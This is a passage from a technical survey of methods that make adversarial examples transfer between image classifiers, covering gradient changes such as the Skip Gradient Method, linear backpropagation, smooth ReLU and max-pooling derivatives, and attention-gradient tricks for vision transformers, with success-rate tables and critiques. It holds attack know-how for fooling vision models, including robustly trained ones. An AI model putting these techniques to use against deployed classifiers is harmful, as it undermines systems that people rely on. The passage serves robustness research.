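They also extend the method to Inception-v3, which has no skip connections but does have parallel branches of different lengths. Multiplying by $\gamma$ at every convolutional layer gives the four branches of a typical block weights of $\gamma$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. The factor of $\gamma$ common to all four does not affect the sign of the gradient, so in effect the attack reduces only the gradient through the two longer branches.

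Wang, Mo and colleagues combined SGM with 35 attacks, using $\gamma = 0.6$ and a budget of 16. The table below shows results for three of these attacks, averaged over ten target models: seven CNNs, two transformers and the hybrid Visformer. SMI-FRSM changes how the attack scales the gradient, and SIA applies different transformations to different parts of the image. Each cell gives the success rate without SGM, then with it.

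| Surrogate | Skip connections | PGD | SMI-FRSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | – | 51.5% → 61.9% | 55.0% → 64.2% |
| ViT-B | yes | 12.0% → 15.6% | 23.0% → 26.6% | 39.3% → 48.3% |
| Inception-v3 | no | 17.1% → 26.7% | 36.6% → 47.4% | 22.3% → 49.9% |

In the published PGD results for ResNet-50, SGM raises the success rate on ResNet-152 from 54.54% to 99.98%. This looks like an error, so the table omits that comparison.

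SGM improved transfer from ViT-B to every target under all three attacks, but plain PGD still transferred poorly. Its success rate rose only from 8.0% to 10.3% on ResNet-152 and from 26.0% to 32.6% on TNT-S, another transformer. With MLP-Mixer as the source, adding SGM to input diversity raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points on the transformer ConViT-B and 7.3 points on VGG-16.

SGM also helped targeted attacks. In a 300-step attack on ResNet-50, it raised the share of images that VGG-16 classified as the chosen wrong label from 37.9% to 63.5%. For ConViT-B, the share rose from 3.4% to 10.8%.

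Inception-v3 gained more than ViT-B under all three attacks, even though only ViT-B has skip connections. The size of the gap may be misleading, because $\gamma = 0.6$ is close to the best value for Inception-v3, while smaller values tend to work better for networks with skip connections. Even so, SGM does not need skip connections to improve transfer, and favouring shorter paths seems to be enough.

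Other changes to the backward pass can make transfer worse. Wang, Mo and colleagues compared SGM with a method that ignores the gradient through parameters classed as unimportant. On Inception-v3, that method lowered the average success of PGD from 17.1% to 11.0%. So the improvement from SGM depends on which parts of the gradient it reduces.

In ViT-B, reducing only the gradient through the MLPs did not improve transfer. Reducing the gradient through attention did, but removing almost all of it made transfer worse than with the ordinary attack. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that attention captures both useful information and features specific to the surrogate.

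An attack can even create short gradient paths that the trained network never had. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, split each convolution kernel $k$ into a fixed kernel $I$, which adds up the input channels, and the remainder $k-I$. The two parts together give exactly the original output, but the attack can reduce the gradient through the remainder and treat the fixed part as a skip connection. The method also changes the gradient through the activation functions and searches for the best weight on each path, using VGG-19 to check how well one-step adversarial examples transfer.

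With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, their success rates were as follows.

| Target | I-FGSM | SGM | Path search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 51.0% | 82.8% | 96.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 23.5% | 53.2% | 83.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.1% | 11.7% | 50.3% |

The improvement on ViT-B/16 is striking because ordinary attacks crafted on CNNs transfer to it poorly. It suggests that much of ResNet-152's weakness as a surrogate for attacking ViTs comes from how the usual attacks use its gradient. The artificial skip connections may not explain all of the improvement, since the method also changes the activations and uses a second network to choose the paths. Several of the baseline rates match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal place, so the comparison is only partly a new test of SGM.

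### Why shorter paths might transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information, such as edges and textures, which different networks are more likely to share. The ResNet-18 experiment fits this view, because the attack worked best when it bypassed the last two modules, where a network usually computes its more abstract features. The effect of $\gamma$ on DenseNets also fits. Transfer improved as $\gamma$ fell to about 0.5 but worsened below that, perhaps because the attack lost high-level information about the object's class.

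But neither result measures what information a path carries or whether other networks use it. Almost any explanation in which the modules contribute both useful and surrogate-specific information would predict the same curve. A more direct test would split the gradient by how many modules each path crosses and measure how well each part aligns with the gradients of other networks.

The gains on Inception-v3 and from artificial skip connections also weaken the idea that trained skip connections are special. Low-level information could still be the cause, since a short branch could also carry more of it.

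Wang, Mo and colleagues describe the effect somewhat differently, concluding that SGM moves the attack from local to global features. They used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, to show which pixels mattered in DenseNet-121. As $\gamma$ fell from 1 to 0.5, the highlighted areas spread from small regions to more of the image, and ResNet-50 became less confident in the correct class. However, they illustrate this with only four images, and a larger highlighted area does not by itself show that the features are low-level.

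They also give a mathematical argument based on the idea that examples transfer better when they move away from the distribution of the training data. For a simplified residual model with two inputs and two classes, they prove that some $\gamma$ below 1 makes the attack align with that direction at least as well as the ordinary gradient does. The proof compares the ordinary gradient only with the limit as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so it does not explain why a moderate decay works best in real networks, where removing the modules' gradients entirely hurts transfer.

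Curvature could explain part of the improvement. For a very small budget, a network's own gradient gives the best attack on that network, so changing it should weaken the direct attack. Wu and colleagues found that SGM gave no benefit in direct one-step attacks with budgets below 2, but helped at larger budgets. With a budget of 16, it raised FGSM's direct success rate from 71.5% to 76.9% on ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% on DenseNet-201. The gradient through the shorter paths may therefore give a better attack direction for larger perturbations, even when the attack is not transferred to another network.

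However, most of the transfer gain appears only with repeated steps. SGM improved the transfer of FGSM examples from ResNet-152 to the six other networks by 1 to 6 points, compared with 26 to 35 points for 10-step PGD. The two tests used different values of $\gamma$, but the gap suggests that SGM mainly helps by stopping an iterative attack from overfitting to the surrogate.

SGM also makes larger changes to images than PGD does within the allowed limit. In Wu and colleagues' tests, its changes had a root-mean-square size of 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 6.3 for PGD. Larger changes usually transfer better, so this could explain some of SGM's gain. The size difference probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the momentum method produced changes of 12.6 and still transferred less well than SGM from ResNet-152.

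Another explanation concerns how changes to different pixels combine. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, call this the interaction between the changes. For two pixels, it is the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each alone. If each change alone raises the attack's score by 1 and both together raise it by 5, the interaction is 3. For a whole image, they average such effects over many combinations of pixels.

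A perturbation with large interactions depends on the combined effect of many input changes on the surrogate, and the same combination may not affect another network. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions on average than single-step attacks. In tests between ResNets and DenseNets, perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well, even among perturbations of the same Euclidean length. Penalizing interactions during the attack also improved transfer, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that interactions reduce transfer.

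They argue that SGM works by reducing these interactions, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the argument to more attacks. This would help explain why SGM is more useful over many steps than in one. It is also compatible with Wu and colleagues' view, since simpler features might need less coordination between pixels. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare SGM with an ordinary attack that penalizes interactions, keeping the level of interaction and the size of the changes the same in both. If SGM still transferred better, the information carried by the shorter paths would probably matter too.

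## Activation functions and pooling

The path search by Xu and colleagues also changed the gradient through the activation functions. Interest in activations goes back to an early explanation of transfer by Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost like linear models trained on the same data. Such models would learn similar weights and so have similar gradients. If this is right, making a surrogate more linear should help its adversarial examples transfer.

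The hypothesis has long been controversial. *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists several objections, including a finding that shallow classifiers, which are closer to linear, are just as vulnerable as deep ones. But these objections mostly concern why adversarial examples exist. The nearly orthogonal gradients that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet challenge the hypothesis more directly as an explanation of transfer.

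### Removing ReLUs from the surrogate

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the hypothesis by making a surrogate more linear. They started with a VGG-19 with batch normalization, which classified 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and removed every ReLU from its last two convolutional blocks. This made the network less accurate, so they trained it further, attacking it after each epoch.

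The targets were a wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer), a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. The table shows transfer to the wide ResNet with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. All the targets classified the 5,000 test images correctly before the attack.

| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.5% | 64.3% |
| ReLUs removed, no further training | 28.7% | 76.7% |
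| ReLUs removed, best epoch of further training | 55.4% | 91.4% |

Removing the ReLUs immediately improved the transfer of I-FGSM examples, even though it made the network a worse classifier. FGSM examples transferred better only after some further training. Transfer peaked at around 80 epochs, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They chose the best epoch using results on the target models, which a real attacker could not do, but after any amount of further training, the surrogate's examples still transferred better than the original network's.

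The weights of the earlier layers also mattered. When Guo and colleagues froze those layers and trained only the linear ones, transfer improved at first but eventually fell below that of the original network, so a surrogate with fewer ReLUs is not always better.

They also trained the more linear network from scratch. It was about as good a surrogate as the fine-tuned version, and again better than the original VGG-19, so transfer to other architectures did not depend on inheriting the original weights. Examples from the fine-tuned version, which had inherited those weights, fooled the original VGG-19 almost every time, while examples from the version trained from scratch fooled it only about as often as they fooled the other targets.

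### Linear backpropagation

Removing ReLUs from the surrogate can make its adversarial examples transfer better, but it also changes the surrogate's predictions and makes them less accurate. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues proposed linear backpropagation, which runs the trained network normally to compute the loss, then skips some of the ReLUs when computing the gradient.

For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \ldots, W_d$ and output $f$, the ordinary gradient is

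$$\nabla_x L = W_1 M_1 W_2 M_2 \cdots M_{d-1} W_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

Each $M_i$ is a diagonal mask matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Linear backpropagation replaces the masks with the identity matrix from a chosen layer onwards, so the gradient passes through inactive units in those layers as if they were active.

Consider a surrogate with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and two hidden units with inputs

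$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2 = 0.1, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 = -0.1$$

Suppose the loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. The second unit is inactive, so the ordinary gradient comes only from the first unit and is $(1, -1)$. Linear backpropagation adds back the second unit's contribution, $2 \times (1, 1)$, which gives $(3, 1)$. A sign step now raises both pixels, whereas the ordinary gradient would have lowered the second.

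Suppose a target has the same weights but a slightly different threshold, with $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.8$. Its second unit is already active, so its true gradient is $(3, 1)$. The table shows both networks' losses after one sign step.

| Network and step size | Loss before | After an ordinary step | After a linear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
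| Target, 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Target, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

On the surrogate, the ordinary gradient is necessarily better for a small step, but with the larger step the second unit switches on and the linear gradient does better. On the target, the linear gradient is better at both step sizes. The linear gradient would be worse there if the second unit were also inactive on the target and stayed inactive during the attack.

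ResNets need a correction. Ignoring the masks usually makes the gradient through a residual module larger, so less of the total comes from the skip connection. SGM works by doing the opposite. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the module's linear gradient by

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\lVert W_i M_i W_{i+1} \rVert_2}{\lVert W_i W_{i+1} \rVert_2}$$

which restores its original size. If ignoring the masks makes a module's gradient four times as large, for example, $\alpha_i$ is 0.25. When all the units are active, $\alpha_i$ is 1 and nothing changes.

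With the original VGG-19 as the surrogate, linear backpropagation raised the I-FGSM transfer rate to the wide ResNet from 64.3% to 91.6%, about the same rate as the best version with ReLUs removed. The average rate over five CIFAR-10 targets rose from 51.5% to 78.4%. On the hardest target, a 272-layer network trained with strong data augmentation, the rate rose from 16.6% to 41.3%.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget, the average over five other CNNs rose from 22.2% to 46.2%, compared with 32.0% for SGM. Combining the two methods raised it to 52.0%, so their benefits only partly overlap. As with SGM, one-step attacks gained much less. FGSM's average on ImageNet rose only from 26.2% to 28.6%.

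### Linear or smooth?

These gains seem to support the linearity hypothesis, but ignoring the masks also removes the sudden jump in ReLU's derivative at zero. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues replaced ReLU's derivative with one that is smooth but not constant. They used the derivative of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta h}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a unit passes on 49% of its gradient when its input is −0.1, 51% when it is 0.1, and less than 1% when it is −10. The smooth derivative therefore acts almost like linear backpropagation for units near the threshold, but still blocks the gradient for those far below it.

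One experiment used I-FGSM to attack a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and varied how many ReLUs, counting back from the output, had a replacement derivative. With the original derivative in every ReLU, the attack had an average success rate of 37.7% on six other networks.

| ReLUs changed | Linear derivative | Smooth derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
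| 11 | 24.7% | 46.1% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

With the linear derivative, transfer improved for the first few ReLUs and then fell well below that of the ordinary attack. At 15 ReLUs, the linear attack fooled the surrogate on only 66% of images, while the smooth attack fooled it on all of them. So once enough ReLU masks are removed, the linear gradient no longer describes the surrogate very well.

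The rates for individual targets are all whole percentages, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used only about 100 images. The small differences near the top of the table could therefore be chance, but the 37-point gap at 15 ReLUs is too large to be.

They conclude that linear backpropagation works because its derivative is continuous, and that its success is therefore not evidence for the linearity hypothesis. The first claim is too simple, because the linear derivative is constant, and so continuous, at every depth, yet using it in many layers made transfer worse. The smooth derivative adds information about which units are active. A better explanation may be that transfer improves when an attack restores the gradient through units that could easily switch on but still ignores those that are far from doing so.

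Their ResNet-50 results also show how much linear backpropagation depends on the rescaling factor. With a budget of 0.03, the ordinary attack averaged 32.0%. Linear backpropagation averaged 31.0% without rescaling and 56.4% with it, so ignoring the masks did not help by itself. The smooth derivative averaged 59.6% without rescaling and 66.4% with it.

### Backward Propagation Attack

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) ran a larger test on 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly. They argue that ReLU and max-pooling hurt transfer by cutting off too much of the gradient, and their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) uses smooth derivatives for both.

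For ReLU, BPA uses the derivative of SiLU, another smooth activation function:

$$\sigma(h)\,\bigl(1 + h\,(1 - \sigma(h))\bigr), \qquad \sigma(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

This derivative is 0.5 at zero and close to ReLU's derivative for inputs far from zero. Unlike the softplus derivative, it doesn't always increase with the input. It is about 1.09 at an input of 2 and −0.09 at an input of −2, so it slightly reverses the gradient through some inactive units.

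For max-pooling, BPA shares the gradient among the positions in each window in proportion to $e^{t z}$, where $z$ is the value at that position and $t$ controls how strongly the largest values dominate. In a window containing 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, ordinary backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the 1.0. With $t = 10$, the 1.0 receives 73% and the 0.9 receives 27%, while the other two receive almost nothing. With $t = 0$, each of the four positions receives 25%.

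The table shows the effect of each change on ResNet-50, with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 8. The average covers six ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained ones.

| Change to the gradient | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | Average of nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 36.9% | 17.6% |
| Linear ReLU | 27.2% | 59.3% | 29.3% |
| Smooth ReLU | 29.4% | 62.8% | 31.0% |
| Smooth max-pooling | 20.3% | 44.7% | 21.7% |
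| Smooth ReLU and max-pooling | 35.4% | 70.7% | 37.1% |

The smooth ReLU derivative beat the linear one on all nine targets, but only by 1 to 3 points. Wang, Tong and He describe this as a comparison of ReLU derivatives alone. However, the linear rates are identical to those in their main comparison, where linear backpropagation apparently includes the rescaling factor. If it does, the rescaling could be making the smooth derivative's advantage look smaller than it is.

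They also tested linearity more directly by changing a random share of the zeros in ReLU's derivative to ones, apparently while running the momentum attack. Average transfer over the nine targets rose from 26.7% with no changes to 32.4% with half of the zeros changed, but making the remaining inactive units linear as well gave no further benefit (32.3%).

If the benefit comes from units near their thresholds, it should shrink when the attack already averages gradients around the image, because small changes to the image switch those units on and off. The results seem to fit this. Linear backpropagation raised the average transfer of the momentum attack by 9.0 points, but by only 4.0 points when the attack also corrected the gradient using 20 nearby points. The gain from BPA fell from 20.2 points to 12.3. The version with 20 nearby points started from a higher transfer rate, but at 41% that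 still left room for larger gains.

*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also changes the gradient through ReLUs. With the change, I-FGSM examples made on Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled Inception-v4, a related CNN, 7.0 percentage points more often. The perturbation budget was 0.3, about ten times the budgets used in most of the tests above if pixels run from 0 to 1.

### The effect of max-pooling

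The 4-point average gain from smoothing max pooling in ResNet-50 is notable because the network has only one max-pooling layer. That layer is near the input, and the whole gradient passes through it before reaching the image.

As with ReLU, restoring part of the max-pooling gradient can work better than restoring all of it. Wang, Tong and He changed a random share of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative to ones. Transfer to Inception-v3 rose from 26.1% to 29.7% when they changed 20% of the zeros, then fell to 24.0% when they changed all of them. On one adversarially trained network, however, transfer kept rising as they changed more zeros, from 14.4% to 20.1%. The best way to handle max-pooling may therefore depend on the target, although BPA's weighted version improved transfer to both kinds of network.

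Setting $t = 0$ spreads the gradient evenly within each window, which treats max-pooling as average pooling, a linear operation. This still beat the ordinary attack, but it was the worst value of $t$ that Wang, Tong and He tried. Transfer improved until $t$ reached about 10. Again, the attack did best when it kept most of the information about which values were largest.

Max-pooling may matter more on VGG-19, where it follows each of the five convolutional blocks. When PGD was run on VGG-19, linear backpropagation raised average transfer from 14.1% to only 15.0%, while BPA raised it to 29.3%. Wang, Tong and He did not test the two parts of BPA separately on VGG-19, so the difference could come from max-pooling, the smoother ReLU derivative or both.

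The small gain from linear backpropagation is hard to reconcile with the original results. On CIFAR-10, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 8, Guo and colleagues raised transfer from VGG-19 to a wide ResNet from 74.9% to 95.4%. Wang, Tong and He found an increase from 65.9% to 67.9% in the same kind of test, but they seem to have used 10 steps instead of 100 and may have changed a different set of layers. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the choice of layers alone can turn a gain on VGG-19 into a loss.

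### Is the ordinary gradient inaccurate?

ReLU and max-pooling set the gradient through inactive units to zero. These zeros are correct, because an inactive unit has no effect on the output when the image changes by a tiny amount, although Wang, Tong and He describe the resulting gradient as imprecise. As in the two-unit example, ignoring the zeros can help only when the step is large enough to change which units are active, or when the attack targets a different network.

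As evidence, they measured how much the surrogate's loss rises after a small step along each gradient. The average rise was 240.5 with BPA and 149.2 with ordinary backpropagation. However, the step was proportional to the gradient's length, so a longer gradient can score higher even if its direction is worse. BPA lets more gradient through, so its gradients may well be longer. Using steps of equal length would give a better comparison of the directions.

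Direct attacks on the surrogate give better evidence that the changed direction can be useful there. In *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran I-FGSM on CIFAR-10 networks, with the same maximum step size per pixel at every step. After five steps, linear backpropagation fooled VGG-16 on 97.8% of images, compared with 71.4% for ordinary backpropagation. For ResNet-50, the rates were 90.2% and 67.0%. After 500 steps, both methods fooled both networks on every image.

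This suggests that linear backpropagation mainly speeds up a direct attack. Speed could also explain some of its advantage in transfer tests with only 10 steps. It can't explain the whole transfer advantage, because Guo and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, by which point the ordinary attack had stopped improving.

### What the theory covers

Li, Guo and colleagues also analyse linear backpropagation mathematically. They consider a network with one hidden layer, $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, whose weights are all drawn at random from a normal distribution. The attack starts from a random input and changes it to bring the network's output closer to its output at $x^*$, which they assume is the best possible adversarial example. The loss is half the squared distance between the two outputs, so the attack lowers it instead of raising it.

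Averaged over the random weights, the ordinary gradient is

$$\frac{d}{2}(x - x^*) + \frac{d}{2\pi}\left(\Theta x^* - \frac{\lVert x^* \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\sin\Theta \; x\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden units and $\Theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $x^*$. Linear backpropagation gives only the first term, so on average a step against its gradient moves straight towards $x^*$. The second term appears because $x$ and $x^*$ activate different units, and it pulls the ordinary attack off course. If the steps are small enough, linear backpropagation is on average at least as close to $x^*$ after any given number of steps, measured by the sum of the absolute pixel differences.

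The theorem cannot explain transfer because it involves only one network. It also does not cover training, deeper networks or the loss that classifiers normally use. A real attacker also does not know $x^*$.

Even for direct attacks, the predicted advantage is small when the perturbation is small. Changing every pixel by 8 in an image with typical pixel values around 130 gives an angle of at most about 0.06 radians. At that angle, the second term is about 2% as large as the first. The large gains on trained networks therefore probably have another cause, such as the way masks interact across many layers.

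### Networks trained with other activations

Linear backpropagation and BPA change how an attack uses a ReLU network. They don't show whether a network trained with a different activation would be a better surrogate, because training would also produce different weights. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a VGG-19 from scratch without its later ReLUs. It was a better surrogate than the standard version, but removing ReLUs is different from replacing them with GELU or SiLU, which are also nonlinear.

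Researchers have tested smooth activations in adversarial training, but they measured robustness to direct attacks, not transfer. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), a ReLU network kept 33.0% accuracy under attack. Training with ReLU in the forward pass and the derivative of a form of softplus in the backward pass raised this to 36.9%, and using softplus in both passes raised it to 38.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the gradient used in training rather than from a smooth activation in the finished network.

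*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found a less consistent effect on CIFAR-10. SiLU improved robustness by about 1 point, but the ranking of the other activations changed when the training set included extra unlabelled images. Even a reliable gain in robustness would be weak evidence of how well the network works as a surrogate.

Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt all use GELU, which has a smooth derivative. At an input of −0.1 the derivative is 0.42, so a unit just below zero still passes on much of its gradient. BPA's change to ReLU would therefore have less gradient loss to correct in these networks, and Wang, Tong and He acknowledge that the method may not apply directly to transformers. The plain ViT results against CNNs give little sign that a smooth derivative is enough to make a surrogate strong under ordinary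 attacks, but ViTs also differ from CNNs in many other ways.

The regression by Hwang and colleagues also can't settle the question, since it included too few CNNs with GELU. A direct test would be to train the same ResNet with ReLU, GELU and SiLU to similar accuracy, then use each version to attack the same target models. Running both the ordinary attack and BPA on the ReLU version would show how much of any difference comes from the gradient and how much from the learned features.

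Linear backpropagation, the softplus derivative and BPA were tested only against CNNs, so it is uncertain whether they help as much against transformers. The path search by Xu and colleagues did help against ViT-B/16, but it changed more than the activations.

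## Attention, tokens and token mixing

Smoothing ReLU and max-pooling is less useful on a transformer, which normally has neither. Much of a transformer's gradient passes through self-attention. Attacks that change this part of the gradient, or give the gradient shorter routes to the image, transfer much better from transformers than ordinary attacks do. Some of these changes also improve transfer when applied to MLP-Mixer and even CNNs, so the gains are not always due to attention.

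### Two routes through self-attention

Let each row of the matrix $Z$ hold one token. A self-attention head multiplies $Z$ by three learned matrices, which give each token a query, a key and a value. It then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{ZW^Q (ZW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,ZW^V$$

where $D$ is the length of each query and key. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the attention weights of token $i$, which are positive and add up to 1. The new token $i$ is the average of all the values with these weights.

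A small change $dZ$ to the tokens changes the output by

$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,ZW^V$$

The first term describes changes to the content of the tokens, which pass through the values while the attention weights stay fixed. The second describes changes to the attention weights, which alter how the tokens are mixed while their content stays fixed.

The two routes can contribute to the gradient with opposite signs. Suppose two tokens are single numbers, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, and $D$ and all three matrices equal 1. Token 1's attention weights are then 0.88 on itself and 0.12 on token 2. Raising token 2 by a small amount $h$ raises token 1's output by $0.12h$ through the values. But it also shifts weight towards token 2, which has the lower value, and this lowers the output by $0.21h$. The ordinary gradient is therefore −0.09, while the route through the values alone gives +0.12.

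A target might have the same values as the surrogate but attention scores half as large. Its gradient would then be +0.07, the sum of +0.27 through the values and −0.20 through the attention weights. An attack that ignored the route through the surrogate's attention weights would move token 2 in the right direction for this target, while the ordinary attack would move it in the wrong direction. The ordinary attack would be right if the target's scores were the same as the surrogate's.

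### Pay No Attention and PatchOut

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues propose Pay No Attention, a method that ignores the gradient through the attention weights by setting $dA$ to zero in the backward pass. This leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged.

In a preliminary test, they ran 10 steps of I-FGSM on ViT-B/16 with 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16. They divided the network's 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tried all eight ways of keeping or dropping the gradient through the attention weights in each group. Success on other models fell as more groups kept that gradient. Dropping it everywhere raised the success rate from 29.9% to 42.5%. (Their later table gives 27.0% for what seems to be the same ordinary attack.)

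The Skip Gradient Method, by contrast, worsened transfer from ViT-B when it removed almost all the gradient through attention. Pay No Attention still lets the gradient flow through the values, which may be the more useful part of the gradient.

Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Attention weights may be highly specific to each model, and ignoring them may reduce the interactions between changes to different patches. Wang, Ren and colleagues had linked such interactions to poor transfer.

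Their second method, PatchOut, applies the perturbation to a random 130 of the 196 image patches at each step and updates only those. They based it on another preliminary test, which computed perturbations for ten random patches at a time and added them together. When enough of these perturbations were added, the sum transferred better than a perturbation computed on the whole image at once.

In a 10-step attack, PatchOut updates an average patch only 6.6 times. At 1.6 per step, the patch's pixels can change by about 10.6, well below the budget of 16. The full attack compensates by adding a loss term that rewards perturbations with a large Euclidean norm. The table shows what each part contributes with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

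| Parts used | ViTs | Standard CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Length term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Pay No Attention | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| PatchOut and length term | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

Pay No Attention has the largest effect of the three. But the length term, which isn't specific to transformers, also improves transfer considerably, so some of the full attack's advantage probably comes from making larger changes within the same budget.

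Adding Pay No Attention to the other two parts of the attack improves transfer by 10 points on ViTs and 12 points on standard CNNs. The similar gains suggest that the gradient through the attention weights is mostly specific to the surrogate. If different transformers adjusted their attention in similar ways, that gradient would be useful against other ViTs, and ignoring it should have helped less on ViTs than on CNNs.

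The main tests used four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S and Visformer-S. The targets were eight ViTs (including these four), four standard CNNs and three robustly trained CNNs. All the models classified the test images correctly before the attack. The table averages the results over the surrogates and excludes attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | ViTs | Standard CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
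|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 26.2% | 14.2% | 6.2% |
| Momentum | 49.1% | 35.6% | 21.5% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 52.3% | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| Full attack | 58.7% | 42.6% | 22.4% |
| Full attack with momentum | 59.7% | 48.8% | 30.1% |
| Full attack with Skip Gradient Method | 63.5% | 52.3% | 31.4% |

Wei and colleagues say the two combined attacks used only ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. But the figures for these attacks are probably averages over all four surrogates, because the momentum and Skip Gradient figures printed beside them are.

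Momentum accounts for most of the improvement over I-FGSM. Against the robustly trained CNNs, the full attack without momentum is less than 1 point better than momentum alone. A fair test of the transformer-specific methods must therefore use momentum in every attack.

### Token gradient regularization

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, using the same four surrogates, budget and step count, and nearly the same targets. They ran every attack with momentum.

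Token gradient regularization (TGR) is based on the assumption that unusually large gradients on a few tokens reflect peculiarities of the surrogate. In the MLPs and the layers that compute queries, keys and values, TGR sets the largest and smallest token gradients in each channel to zero. In the attention map, where each entry links two tokens, it zeroes the gradients in the whole row and column of an entry with an extreme gradient. TGR also scales down gradients, much as the Skip Gradient Method does, multiplying them by 0.25 in the attention map and the MLPs and by 0.75 in the query, key and value layers.

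The table again averages over the surrogates and excludes attacks on the surrogate itself. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using gradients at random points near the image.

| Attack, with momentum | ViTs | Standard CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 49.8% | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 59.8% | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| Variance tuning | 61.2% | 47.5% | 31.5% |
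| Pay No Attention | 65.2% | 49.4% | 29.3% |
| TGR | 74.0% | 56.7% | 33.8% |

TGR has the highest average on all three groups of targets. Adding PatchOut raises its average on standard CNNs further, to 60.1%.

Variance tuning does nearly as well as Pay No Attention, and slightly better on the adversarially trained CNNs, although it does not use the transformer's structure. Ordinary attacks on transformers therefore seem to transfer poorly partly because the gradient changes too quickly around the image, as it does in many CNNs. However, variance tuning needs extra gradients at every step, while Pay No Attention and TGR need only one.

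Zhang, Huang and colleagues also applied TGR to one part of ViT-B/16 at a time. The momentum attack alone had an average success rate of 29.0% on standard CNNs. TGR raised this to 38.1% when applied only to the attention map, 33.7% for the query, key and value layers, and 30.0% for the MLPs. Applying it to all three parts gave 42.7%.

With the same surrogate and targets, Pay No Attention averaged 38.8%, almost the same as TGR applied only to the attention map. Removing the gradient through the attention weights therefore works about as well as weakening it and cutting out its extreme values. TGR does better than Pay No Attention on ViT-B/16 because it also changes the gradients in the other layers.

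The weights, predictions and direct success rate stay almost the same under TGR, but the explanation for its success is less certain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the average variance of the gradients inside ViT-B/16 was 4.4 with TGR, 19.1 with variance tuning and 38.7 with momentum alone. However, multiplying a gradient by 0.25 cuts its variance to a sixteenth without changing its direction, so TGR would lower the variance even if it removed no tokens. Better evidence is that transfer improved when they removed one token at each extreme instead of none, and fell when they removed more than three.

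### A prediction from every block

Another approach changes what the attack tries to disrupt and leaves the gradient inside each block unchanged. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues developed it in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* after noticing that larger transformers did not make better surrogates. They used three DeiTs with 5, 22 and 86 million parameters. With the momentum attack and a budget of 16, adversarial examples made on the largest, DeiT-B, fooled ResNet-152 slightly less often than those made on the smallest, and less often than those made on VGG-19 with batch normalization.

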